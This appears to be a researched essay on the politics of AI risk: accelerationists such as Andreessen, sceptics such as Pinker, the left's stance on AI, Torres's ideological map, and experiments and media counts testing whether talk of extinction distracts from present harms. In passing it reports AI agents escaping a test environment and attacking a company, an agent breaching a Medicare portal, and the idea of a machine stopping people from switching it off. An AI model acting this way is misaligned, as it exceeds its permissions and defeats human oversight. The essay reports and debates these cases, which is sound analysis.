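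The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, objects that Andreessen resorts to name-calling instead of answering the question "Will AI kill us all?", though Jacobs himself sees no plausible way it would. He also notes that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely patient and compassionate when praising it, but as mere code when responding to people who fear it.

### One enemies list for both camps

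Andreessen criticizes AI ethicists along with the people who fear extinction. He treats "AI safety expert", "AI ethicist" and "AI risk researcher" as one profession whose members "are paid to be doomers". In his account, worry about bias and misinformation is a newer form of the same panic.

He regards rules against biased or hateful output as censorship. He argues that once a framework exists for suppressing even the worst content, officials and activists will keep demanding more suppression, as he says they did with social media. He thinks AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", so whoever decides what it may say will have more power than any social media moderator. This is a serious argument about chatbots, but it is much weaker against a rule on hiring software, because a program that wrongly rejects Black applicants isn't expressing an opinion that needs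 protection.

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a 5,200-word essay (Fortune, 2023). In it he says that a "mass demoralization campaign" has run for six decades under various names. The names reprinted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) begin with "existential risk" and include "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "sustainability" and "risk management". He says his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people, and that many of these ideas derive from Communism. He also lists regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels as enemies, according to a longer extract in Scanalyst's *Marc Andreessen*.

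At the time, Andreessen had influence beyond the right. According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), he had influence with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, who had invited him to an expert forum on AI held eight days after the manifesto appeared. The same article described a separate camp of critics, many of them academics, who dismissed both his optimism and the calls for a pause as hype. In a conversation that his firm reposted in January 2026, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) defended the manifesto as a case for growth and abundance.

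### The argument that delay costs lives

Accelerationists' most important moral claim is that caution also causes deaths. Andreessen argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. If so, people whom AI would have saved will die during a pause. He calls such deaths "a form of murder", and 404 Media centred its report on his manifesto on that phrase. Axios thought his argument would have been powerful if he had stopped there instead of adding a list of enemies.

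The argument corrects a real bias. People can identify the victims when a regulator approves a dangerous drug, and the families complain, but nobody knows which patients a good drug would have saved if a regulator delays it. Andreessen's historical example is nuclear power, where he blames the precautionary principle, the rule of holding back a new technology until it is known to be safe, for stopping the spread of civilian reactors.

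The strength of this argument depends on what a pause would achieve. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose that AI could prevent all of these deaths and that a pause delayed this by one year, so that 60 million more people died. Even counting only people now alive, the pause would save more lives in expectation than the delay lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 60 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points. If AI would save only one million people a year, the threshold falls to 0.0125 points. An accelerationist therefore can't defeat the case for a pause by citing large benefits alone, and also has to argue that slowing down would do almost nothing for safety.

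In Palladium, a magazine about governance and technology, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that advocates of slower AI development can't name any mechanism by which it would lead to more care or better decisions. The one exception he allows is Yudkowsky's plan to wait until unrelated breakthroughs make humans more intelligent. Amodei has since offered another mechanism, arguing that researchers need time to make safety methods catch up with the models. Landau-Taylor could fairly reply that nobody knows how much time they need, or whether companies would spend it on safety.

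### The argument from competition with China

Andreessen's other reason for haste is China. He calls Chinese dominance of AI the single greatest risk, because in his view the Communist Party sees AI as a means of controlling populations and intends to export it through telecommunications networks, foreign loans and consumer apps. On this reasoning, if the United States slowed down alone, a worse government would control the same technology. He borrows his strategy from Ronald Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose". Guzman (2023) reported that Andreessen wants governments to join companies and scientists in this effort, which is a large exception to his dislike of state involvement.

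He also doubts that a worldwide ban could work. Anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and open-source software, he says, so enforcement would require a world government that monitored every computer. That is true of small models, but training the most powerful ones takes huge numbers of advanced chips in data centres that are hard to hide, so a narrower agreement on those models is more practical than he suggests.

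The China argument is strong against an unconditional American pause but weaker against an agreement that includes China. It supports restricting Chinese access to chips, which Amodei and Bannon both want, at least as well as it supports building faster. The argument also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful systems will control them. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody can control them, it makes little difference which country builds them first.

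### Sceptics outside the tech right

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has rejected the extinction warnings for years without accepting Andreessen's politics. He supports effective altruism in what he calls its original, lower-case version. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that the advocates start with a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another".

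The complaint that a forecast relies on too many assumptions has a mathematical basis. If a forecast needs five independent assumptions and each has a 50% chance of being true, all five will hold only about 3% of the time. If each has an 80% chance, that rises to about 33%. A sceptic therefore has to show which assumptions are weak, not just that there are many.

Pinker (2026) wrote *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* after Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker calls most extinction scenarios preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. He thinks such stories confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He also rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that can grow without limit. He argues that any intelligent system is good at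 some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander responds mostly by comparing Pinker's past doubts with AI's progress. In 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker began doubting that AI would become much more intelligent, and he expressed similar doubts in 2022 and 2023. Early models couldn't add one trophy to two, GPT-4 could, and later models went much further. Alexander also cites research in which a single general factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. He compares Pinker's objection to saying that no machine can be bigger than a human because size has several dimensions, even though a cruise ship is clearly bigger.

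This is a good answer to anyone who expects progress to stop soon. It works less well against Pinker's point about experiments, because a system that beats people on every test might still have to wait months for laboratory results. Advocates can also say that the paperclip story doesn't require a desire to dominate, since having more resources and preventing people from switching it off would help a machine achieve almost any goal.

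Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which begins with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. He notes that Alexander has put the probability of extinction between one in five and one in three, and dismisses such estimates as "moods with decimal points". Robbins (2026) quotes that phrase with approval in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Writing in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, Robbins observes that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

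That makes Pinker an awkward ally for accelerationists. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on his September letter, he worries about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. He also admits that he underestimated the ability of language models and the recklessness of the companies releasing them. He recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight and accountability, which is much more than Andreessen would accept.

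Other sceptics find the incidents of 2026 reassuring. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compares the most alarming ones to crash tests on cars without seatbelts or airbags, which would be poor evidence of how safe ordinary cars are. The comparison is a useful warning against treating every laboratory result as a forecast, but the Hugging Face agents escaped their test environment and attacked a real company. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, draws the opposite lesson from an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal. He considers the danger real but mundane, and thinks the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making it worse.

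### The claim that the advocates started the race

Landau-Taylor mainly argues that AI safety advocates keep bringing about what they fear. By spreading the belief that superintelligent AI was achievable and immensely powerful, he says, they inspired the founding of OpenAI and other leading laboratories. They are now telling governments the same thing. He predicts that the American government will respond by developing AI for military purposes, as it has done with every powerful new technology it took seriously in the past hundred years, rather than by regulating AI to a halt.

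The history is largely right, as effective altruists did help start OpenAI and Anthropic. Pinker also notes the irony that many people driving the race came from the community that warned against it. How much difference the advocates made is less clear, because a technology this profitable would have attracted investors anyway. The argument about governments has a similar weakness, since officials who want military AI can point to China and don't need Yudkowsky to persuade them.

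Landau-Taylor's argument also fits badly with Andreessen's. If AI safety advocates inspired what Landau-Taylor calls the greatest AI breakthroughs of his lifetime, an accelerationist has reason to thank them. The criticism still deserves an answer from anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe, because it concerns whether their strategy works. But Landau-Taylor shares Andreessen's contempt for work on present harms. He says that, in practice, people worried about misinformation and algorithmic bias want to censor chatbots.

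### Testing the capture argument

In October 2025 Sacks, then still at the White House, applied the bootlegger argument to Anthropic. He accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and blamed it for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

If the argument is right, leading companies should support safety rules that cost newcomers more than they cost the leaders. Some evidence fits this prediction. In May 2023, three weeks before Andreessen's essay, Sam Altman asked the Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful models. Amodei's plan for a slower pace also fits, because an agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly closely resembles a cartel, even if its purpose is to prevent a disaster.

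The bills that safety advocates supported do not fit as well with the claim that regulation helps market leaders. California's SB 1047 was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would not have covered most start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024, while Anthropic gave it qualified support after amendments. The opponents may have been acting in their own interest, as Andreessen would expect of any company, but three market leaders would hardly have fought a bill that favored them. If such regulation favored OpenAI, one also would not expect its president, Brockman, to help fund the super PAC Leading the Future.

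This evidence counts less against Sacks's narrower charge, because Anthropic did support some of the rules. A company that already publishes safety tests may gain from a law that forces its rivals to do the same, but an honest company would support that law too. The obligations a company will accept before its competitors have to are a better sign of its motives. Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-level access is some evidence of sincerity, though it also earns the company goodwill.

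Andreessen's Baptists-and-bootleggers model also applies to the accusers, including Andreessen himself. He ends his essay by promising to back AI engineers with his firm's money, so he stands to profit if governments don't regulate them. That could make him a bootlegger for deregulation, with sincere accelerationists as his Baptists. Jacobs points out that Andreessen never examines his own motives.

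Catastrophic-risk advocates reply that some insiders have given up good jobs to speak out. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Coxon later left Anthropic. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, supported Coxon and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November 2026 that people could lose control of self-improving systems. Meta had opposed SB 1047, so his warning is hard to explain as part of a long campaign for regulation, although he still works for a company that sells AI.

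The resignations are stronger evidence against the hype argument than against Andreessen's version, because he already accepts that the Baptists are sincere. The writer in Prospect suspects that the industry has promoted the myth of its own genius so well that its members now believe it. Employees can be sincere and still be wrong, and knowing how to train a model doesn't give them special knowledge of how societies respond to one.

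### What the tech right wants that AI ethics rejects

Andreessen's programme would let large companies, start-ups and open-source developers all build AI as fast as they can. It contains no rules on bias, and he regards such rules as the work of "thought police". The Trump administration took a similar position in July 2025 with an order against what it called "woke AI" in government. AI ethics researchers, by contrast, want the law to require companies to correct bias.

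The two sides also disagree about liability. Andreessen says that hacking, theft and making biological weapons are already crimes, so "we don't even need new laws", and that governments can ban any new misuse when someone identifies it. This approach covers criminals who use AI as a tool, but it offers little to a job applicant rejected by a faulty program, because nobody intended the harm and the applicant may never learn of it. AI ethicists therefore want to hold the companies themselves accountable.

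Andreessen trusts the market on jobs and inequality. He argues that automation creates new work by lowering prices, which leaves people with more money to spend on other things, and that greed will lead AI companies to sell cheaply to everyone. Critics in AI ethics doubt that the gains will reach workers who label data or lose bargaining power, and they want labour protections.

Andreessen proposes driving AI into the economy "as fast and hard as we possibly can", which would take many more data centres. Trump signed an order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for them. More data centres would increase AI's use of energy and other resources, to which Gebru and Torres object.

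## Who says the two critiques converged, and who denies it

Camps that want such different laws can still attack the same people, and observers disagree about what that means. Häggström found that people had proposed all three ways of grouping two of the camps against the third. Those who speak of convergence group AI ethicists with accelerationists. Torres groups catastrophic-risk advocates with accelerationists. Häggström himself wants AI ethicists and catastrophic-risk advocates to join forces against accelerationism.

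### The claim of shared disbelief

According to the convergence claim, left and right both attack AI safety advocates because neither side believes in transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. The clearest public example is the Munk Debate of June 2023, on whether AI poses an existential risk. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argued that it doesn't. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued that it does. Häggström, who classes LeCun as an accelerationist and Mitchell as an AI ethicist, finds their pairing somewhat awkward.

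"Disbelief" can mean doubting that AI will become very powerful, or doubting that very powerful AI would be dangerous. Bender and Hanna hold the first doubt. Andreessen holds only the second, since he expects AI to save the world, which it could hardly do if it were weak. The camps share a narrower doubt, about whether AI will escape human control. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) suggest that the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety stems from different views of how likely this is. AI ethicists generally consider the chance negligible, and so does Andreessen.

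The two groups of critics reach that conclusion for opposite reasons, so they would respond differently to new evidence. A model that could do the work of a good engineer would be a problem for those who thought AI was too weak to be dangerous, but accelerationists would celebrate it.

### The complaint that the left gave up the subject

In early 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans started a wide argument about the left's disbelief about AI with his Transformer article *The left is missing out on AI*. He begins by quoting Joshua Achiam, head of mission alignment at OpenAI, who said the left has "completely abdicated their role" in discussing humanity's long-range future. As evidence, he quotes pieces in The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1 that all describe language models as machines that predict or rearrange words without thinking.

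Kagan-Kans traces this view to Bender, who wrote the "stochastic parrot" paper with Gebru and two others. Bender holds that a system trained only on the form of language cannot "in principle" learn meaning. Kagan-Kans points out that no improvement in the models could refute this claim, so magazine writers who use it as a forecast have mistaken a theory of meaning for a theory of what the models can do. He compares them to conservatives who used to point out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which is correct but is a poor guide to how much heat the gas traps.

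His best example of the consequences comes from the magazine n+1, which predicted in autumn 2025 that AI progress would stall. A few weeks later, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that he credits with bringing AI into daily life. He adds that people who think AI is fake have no reason to prepare for it, because they can just wait for the bubble to burst.

He is less fair about jobs. He finds it bizarre that the novelist Cory Doctorow expects bosses to replace workers with AI that can't do the work, but Doctorow's view isn't contradictory. A company can replace its call-centre staff with a bad chatbot and still save money, as long as its customers have nowhere else to go.

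His explanation of the left's attitude is more persuasive than his mockery of it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a Cambridge research programme on AI, told him that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress had disproportionately moved to industry, partly because they need its computing power. Those who stayed in universities were therefore more sceptical on average. Peer review is also slow, so a newly published paper may describe models a generation or two old. Many on the left trust professors and distrust companies, so they hear mostly from the sceptics.

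Kagan-Kans's account of the right weakens the claim of shared disbelief. He thinks accelerationists, industrialists in the Trump administration and Bannon's followers agree that AI is "not a fake technology", whatever else divides them. He also finds conservative magazines such as Commentary and The New Atlantis better informed than their left-wing counterparts. On his account, left and right didn't converge, because the left stopped discussing AI's future while the right continued.

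Other commentators had made similar complaints. In early 2025, the forecaster Nate Silver singled out the left in *It's time to come to grips with AI*, while arguing that society needs a well-informed left, right and centre. Jesse Singal accused left-wing critics of "denialism" in *AI Is Too Consequential For Half-Baked Lefty Critiques*, partly because he had found an AI model to be a good editor of his drafts.

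The evidence covers intellectuals better than it covers the left as a whole. Kagan-Kans concedes that left-of-centre politicians take AI more seriously than the magazines do, and names Sanders and Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who was running for Congress on AI regulation. A historian who commented on the article said that humanities scholars mostly worry about what chatbots do to education, which assumes that the chatbots work. Even the magazines have changed. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), by Garrison Lovely, treats AI's existential risks as real and blames the industry's concentrated power, although Lovely also uses "existential" for extreme disruption of the labour market. Later that month, Andrew Day's *The Left Is Right About AI* (2026), in The American Conservative, sided with the left and warned against letting polarisation prevent careful thought. Day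 treated concern about AI as a left-wing position, which would have made little sense if the left were still ignoring the subject.

### The reply that the left is winning

Brian Merchant, who writes the newsletter Blood in the Machine, answered Kagan-Kans with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He cites polls showing that more Americans are concerned than enthusiastic about AI, local coalitions that have often stopped data centres, and majority support for AI laws in states such as New York, Colorado and California. In 2023 the public cheered striking actors and screenwriters who wanted to stop executives from using AI to undermine their jobs. Merchant credits much of this to left-liberal criticism of AI's effects on labour, energy and artists' rights, though he concedes that AI executives helped by predicting mass unemployment. He suspects that people who call the left ignorant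 want to change the terms of the debate.

The two writers are measuring different things, so both could be right. Residents can defeat a data centre and still misjudge what its machines can do. Merchant also doesn't fit the description of a denier. In a conversation the Carnegie Endowment published, he said he wouldn't go so far as to call AI useless, and accepted that it can write code. Another reply, on the website Aftermath, also focuses on what companies do with AI, which is to force it on workers and clients who don't like it.

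Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, mostly agrees with Kagan-Kans, although she is on Merchant's side politically. Her organisation, TechEquity, leads a Californian coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups. She says disbelief in AI is widespread among her colleagues, and that the left owes much of its support to the industry's conduct. In her view, the right talks about children, relationships and what it means to be human, while the left offers "governance frameworks and economic theories".

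Bracy argues that whether AGI is near "doesn't really matter", at least politically, because AI is already reshaping society. That argument holds for a law on hiring software, which would be worth having at any level of AI capability. It is weaker for a proposal to halt the training of new models, because the case for a halt depends on how dangerous the next models are likely to be.

In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, written after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Merchant (2026) still denies that AI will exterminate humanity, but he thinks the idea may help the movement against big technology companies. His position doesn't fit the usual labels, since someone who fully accepted the distraction argument would expect the idea to hurt that movement.

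### Torres's map

Torres denies that AI ethics and the right have anything important in common. In a Truthdig essay written after OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in 2023, Torres asks readers to picture a map of ideologies that is five feet on each side. Accelerationism and effective altruism are about an inch apart on it, and AI ethics is about three feet from both. By effective altruism, Torres mainly means its longtermist wing.

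Torres compares the two groups mainly by their ultimate goals. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, wants civilisation to capture and use as much energy as possible. Longtermists want the universe to contain as much value as possible, which could mean trillions of happy digital people in computer simulations. Either goal would require spreading through space and climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Both groups want the beings who do this to be conscious, but neither insists that they be biological. Torres calls their remaining disagreement, over how risky AGI is and whether governments should regulate it, a "family dispute" and says both sides are "equally dangerous in their own ways".

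Some of the best evidence for this comes from AI safety advocates. When someone asked online whether there was a word for accelerationism about everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's institute answered "doomer". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days during Altman's absence, described himself as both a doomer and an accelerationist about everything except human-level AI. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI.

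In his Prospect column, Zuckerman groups the two camps together for a related reason. Both claim to know what will benefit people in the distant future. He recommends humility because planners do badly with problems far from their own experience, and he gives the failures of international development as an example.

Häggström once found it "patently absurd" to pair AI safety advocates with accelerationists, but reading Torres changed his mind a little. As he understands Torres's argument, advocates who now want to slow down will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they believe someone has solved the alignment problem. He sees some signs of this. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and kept racing. Until about 2022, many safety researchers avoided calling for slower progress for fear of looking like Luddites.

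He is more critical of how Gebru and Torres quote their opponents. They quote Hinton's view that superintelligence is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but they cut the end of his sentence, where he says that bias and discrimination are happening now and that people need to confront them urgently. Without that ending, Hinton appears to dismiss present harms.

The map is accurate about the far future, but it is misleading about legislation because legislators vote on whether companies may train more powerful models, and under what conditions. Bensinger and Shear are enthusiastic about technology, with AGI the one exception, and Torres sides with Yudkowsky against Andreessen on whether to limit its development. The map would be a better guide to legislation if AI companies announced that they had solved alignment, because it would then matter a great deal whether the advocates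 still wanted limits.

### The case that the quarrel was avoidable

Bristow and colleagues consider it a stereotype that AI ethicists and AI safety researchers form two hostile camps. They find that both groups blame harm on competitive pressure and weak accountability, doubt that companies take responsibility seriously, and support many of the same policy proposals. Both also worry that design flaws will become harder to reverse as society comes to depend on AI. But their values differ. Safety researchers tend to want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethicists prioritize those who already bear the heaviest burdens.

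Their reason for wanting peace comes from political science. When people split into two blocs whose members agree with each other on everything, each bloc loses its "surprising validators", the members who can persuade their own side because nobody expects them to agree with the other. A civil-rights lawyer who worries about losing control of AI can reach colleagues who would ignore Yudkowsky, but neither side hears from her if she has to choose a camp.

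Alexander had called for an alliance in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Users had quickly gotten it to produce racist slurs and instructions for cooking methamphetamine, although OpenAI had tried to prevent both. According to Häggström, Alexander argued that people who want less racist AI now and people who fear "murderbots" later have the same problem, because the companies don't know how to control what they build.

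Some effective altruists have since made a broader case for a coalition, based on the companies' power. They argue that if language models are only stochastic parrots, the pursuit of AGI gives a few firms money, influence and an excuse for selling faulty products. If the models are instead close to superintelligence, the same firms are risking everyone's lives without permission. In both cases the public has reason to slow the research, resist the hype and hold the companies liable for harm, so the coalition's members don't need to agree on how capable the models are.

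This argument supports limiting the companies' freedom, but it gives too little guidance on how far to go. If AI will never be more than a moderately harmful product, its benefits may well outweigh its harms, and stopping research would be a mistake. The partners would also disagree about details, such as whether mandatory tests should check for racial bias or for skill at making biological weapons. A law could require both tests, but only if neither partner traded away the other's test in negotiations.

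The partners also have to trust each other. Häggström finds that demands for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethicists, and that safety researchers rarely object to the ethicists' actual work. Bracy, by contrast, says AI safety groups have more money than hers and seem to save their harshest criticism for the left. Häggström suggests that advocates stop appealing to the interests of people who might live thousands of years from now and instead say that AI may kill us and our families within years, which sounds more urgent.

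Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes a 2026 bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would ban new data centres until Congress passes laws that make AI safe, share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity bills. The bill combines both camps' concerns, much as the coalition's supporters recommend, but Transformer calls it poorly thought out and reports that AI populism isn't working out as traditional safety advocates had hoped.

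The other episode was more encouraging for the coalition. The Future of Life Institute invited people from across what it called the "Bernie-to-Bannon" continuum to a meeting in New Orleans. Bracy went, and had never met 97% of the other attendees, who included religious leaders, right-leaning influencers and parents whose children had died after using chatbots. Over two days they wrote a Pro-Human AI Declaration on corporate power and protecting families. This was joint action in the strict sense, but it involved part of the left, catastrophic-risk advocates and the populist right, not the tech right.

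### What each position predicts

The positions can be tested against what the camps wrote, how they acted on particular bills, and who worked with whom.

| If this is right | Texts | Votes and campaigns | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right share a disbelief | Both dismiss AI's power for the same reasons | AI ethicists and the tech right oppose the same safety bills | Advocates have few allies in either party |
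| The left gave up the subject | Left-wing writers call AI weak, while right-wing writers call it powerful | The right shapes AI law while the left waits for the bubble to burst | Advocates get a better hearing on the right |
| Advocates and accelerationists are one family | Their visions of the future match, and AI ethicists reject both | Advocates drop their demands for limits once they trust the technology | The same donors and companies support both |
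| The quarrel was avoidable | AI ethicists and advocates blame the same companies | Both support bills that cover present and future harms | Coalitions form across the two camps |

Merchant's reply implies the opposite of the second row, that laws on labour and data centres should make progress because the left campaigns for them. Votes on a bill that deals only with catastrophe would be a poor test of the coalition argument, since an AI ethicist might oppose it for leaving out discrimination but support a broader one. A shortage of allies is also hard to interpret. Legislators might avoid the advocates because critics on both sides persuaded them, or because they feared a super PAC's money.

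None of these positions requires the right to have taken its arguments from the left. Even the claim of shared disbelief requires only that the two sides made similar arguments.

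## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

The distraction argument is the easiest part of the AI ethics case to test, because if it is right, something countable, such as news stories or grants about present harms, should shrink as talk of extinction grows. In 2023 both sides mostly asserted their answers. Researchers have since gathered some evidence, but the best of it concerns public opinion, and the critics worry at least as much about regulators, universities and funders.

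### What would confirm the argument

People who call talk of extinction a distraction may be making any of four claims. The simplest is that hearing about extinction makes people worry less about present harms such as biased hiring software. A randomised experiment can test this claim directly.

One claim is that press stories on extinction replace stories on present harms. Confirming it would require counting both kinds of story over time and showing that stories on present harms became rarer than they would otherwise have been. Another claim is that money and talent move from research on present harms to research on extinction, which would show up in funders' records and researchers' careers. A third is that legislators spend their limited time on catastrophe and neglect discrimination or surveillance. Good evidence for this would be a committee that dropped a bill on biased software to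 make room for one on runaway AI.

Much of the dispute over such counts comes from confusing the share of coverage with the amount. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 stories about AI one year, 80 of them on present harms. The next year extinction becomes a popular subject, and the paper prints 300 stories about AI, half of them on present harms. A critic can correctly say that the share of stories on present harms fell from 80% to 50%, while an advocate can correctly say that their number rose from 80 to 150.

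Neither figure shows whether talk of extinction displaced coverage of present harms, because that depends on what the newspaper would have printed otherwise. If new chatbots alone would have led it to print 300 stories with the old mix of topics, then talk of extinction displaced 90 stories about present harms. If talk of extinction made the editors want more stories about AI, then it led to 70 more stories about present harms.

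### Experiments on public concern

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and they balanced each sample for ideology and gender.

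They assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. They realised that this "capability" question mixed up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. They asked all three questions in the third study.

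The headlines about extinction led people to rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 points in the third. If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed those ratings.

| Question about present harms | Scale | Study | Change in points | Adjusted P value |
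|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 to 5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 1 to 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many would produce about three P values below 0.05 by chance alone, so they also adjusted the values upward.

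Six of the seven changes run against the distraction argument, although only one of those six is significant after adjustment. The exception is the second study's result on impact, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would have less impact. That result narrowly misses significance after adjustment, and a critic could reasonably cite it. But the third study was larger, and its answers were less noisy because participants rated every statement, while those in the second rated only one of each kind. The third study's reported figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which is consistent with a small fall in perceived impact but hardly with one of 0.42. It included no Britons, however, so it can't rule out a larger effect in Britain.

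In every group in the third study, including participants who saw extinction headlines, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones and AI more capable of causing them. They rated the two about equally on impact.

These experiments have several limits. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the critics complain about years of coverage. By 2024 most people had probably heard both kinds of warning, so five more headlines may have had little effect. The main test also had people rate each danger separately, so they could rate all of them highly, whereas a budget forces trade-offs. The first two studies included a ranking task, which comes closer to a real trade-off, but the published conclusion about distraction relies on the separate ratings. All three studies took place two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, when extinction was easier to dismiss as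 science fiction.

There appears to be no independent replication and no published rebuttal. Readers have disagreed mostly about how far the result extends. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, whose writer is sympathetic to warnings of extinction, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. She is unlikely to be biased toward people who warn of extinction, since she referred to "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper on social media.

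The claim also depends on warnings of extinction winning people over. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained public mobilisation. If they are right, such campaigns can't have drawn many activists away from other causes, though their organisations work on public engagement with AI and have a professional interest in better messages.

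### Counts of press coverage

The largest count of news articles gives little support to the idea that talk of extinction reduces news coverage of other dangers. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 50.6% mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks, and 7.2% mentioned existential risks. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13%.

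The figures are approximate. The researchers could not access most of the articles they wanted because of paywalls and dead links, and they used a language model to sort the rest. The model put about 15% of 1,060 human-labelled examples in a plainly wrong category. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

But these shares cover the whole period, so they wouldn't reveal whether a newspaper ran fewer stories on bias in the spring of 2023, when the two open letters appeared. The closest evidence on change over time is a much smaller study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024). It classified 74 opinion pieces about AI that leading Swedish newspapers had published by October 2023. Of these, 31 were mainly about short-term risks, 11 were mainly about long-term or existential risks, and 32 were not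 mainly about risk. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT's release, but warnings about short-term risks increased more.

That is the opposite of what displacement predicts, though 11 articles are very few, and one mathematician wrote four of them. No politician, NGO or computer scientist in the sample wrote about long-term risk. One of the study's researchers had co-written an opinion piece in the sample, whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", and a colleague classified that piece.

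Some evidence favours the critics. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of articles with language about danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's release, and that journalists referred more often to "AI risks" without saying which. Such vague alarm could harm the ethicists' cause even if stories about bias kept increasing, because readers who learn only that AI is dangerous have no particular company or practice to object to. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has documented journalism that emphasises claims about extinction. Her examples show that such coverage exists, but they don't measure what it replaced.

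News coverage may focus even more on everyday harms than research does. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news articles with the academic papers in a large catalogue of AI risks and found that the press emphasized tangible effects on society, including misinformation, more than the papers did.

These counts all end before 2026. Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face attack brought extinction far more publicity than the 2023 letters did, so a count from autumn 2026 would be a much better test.

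### Papers and grants

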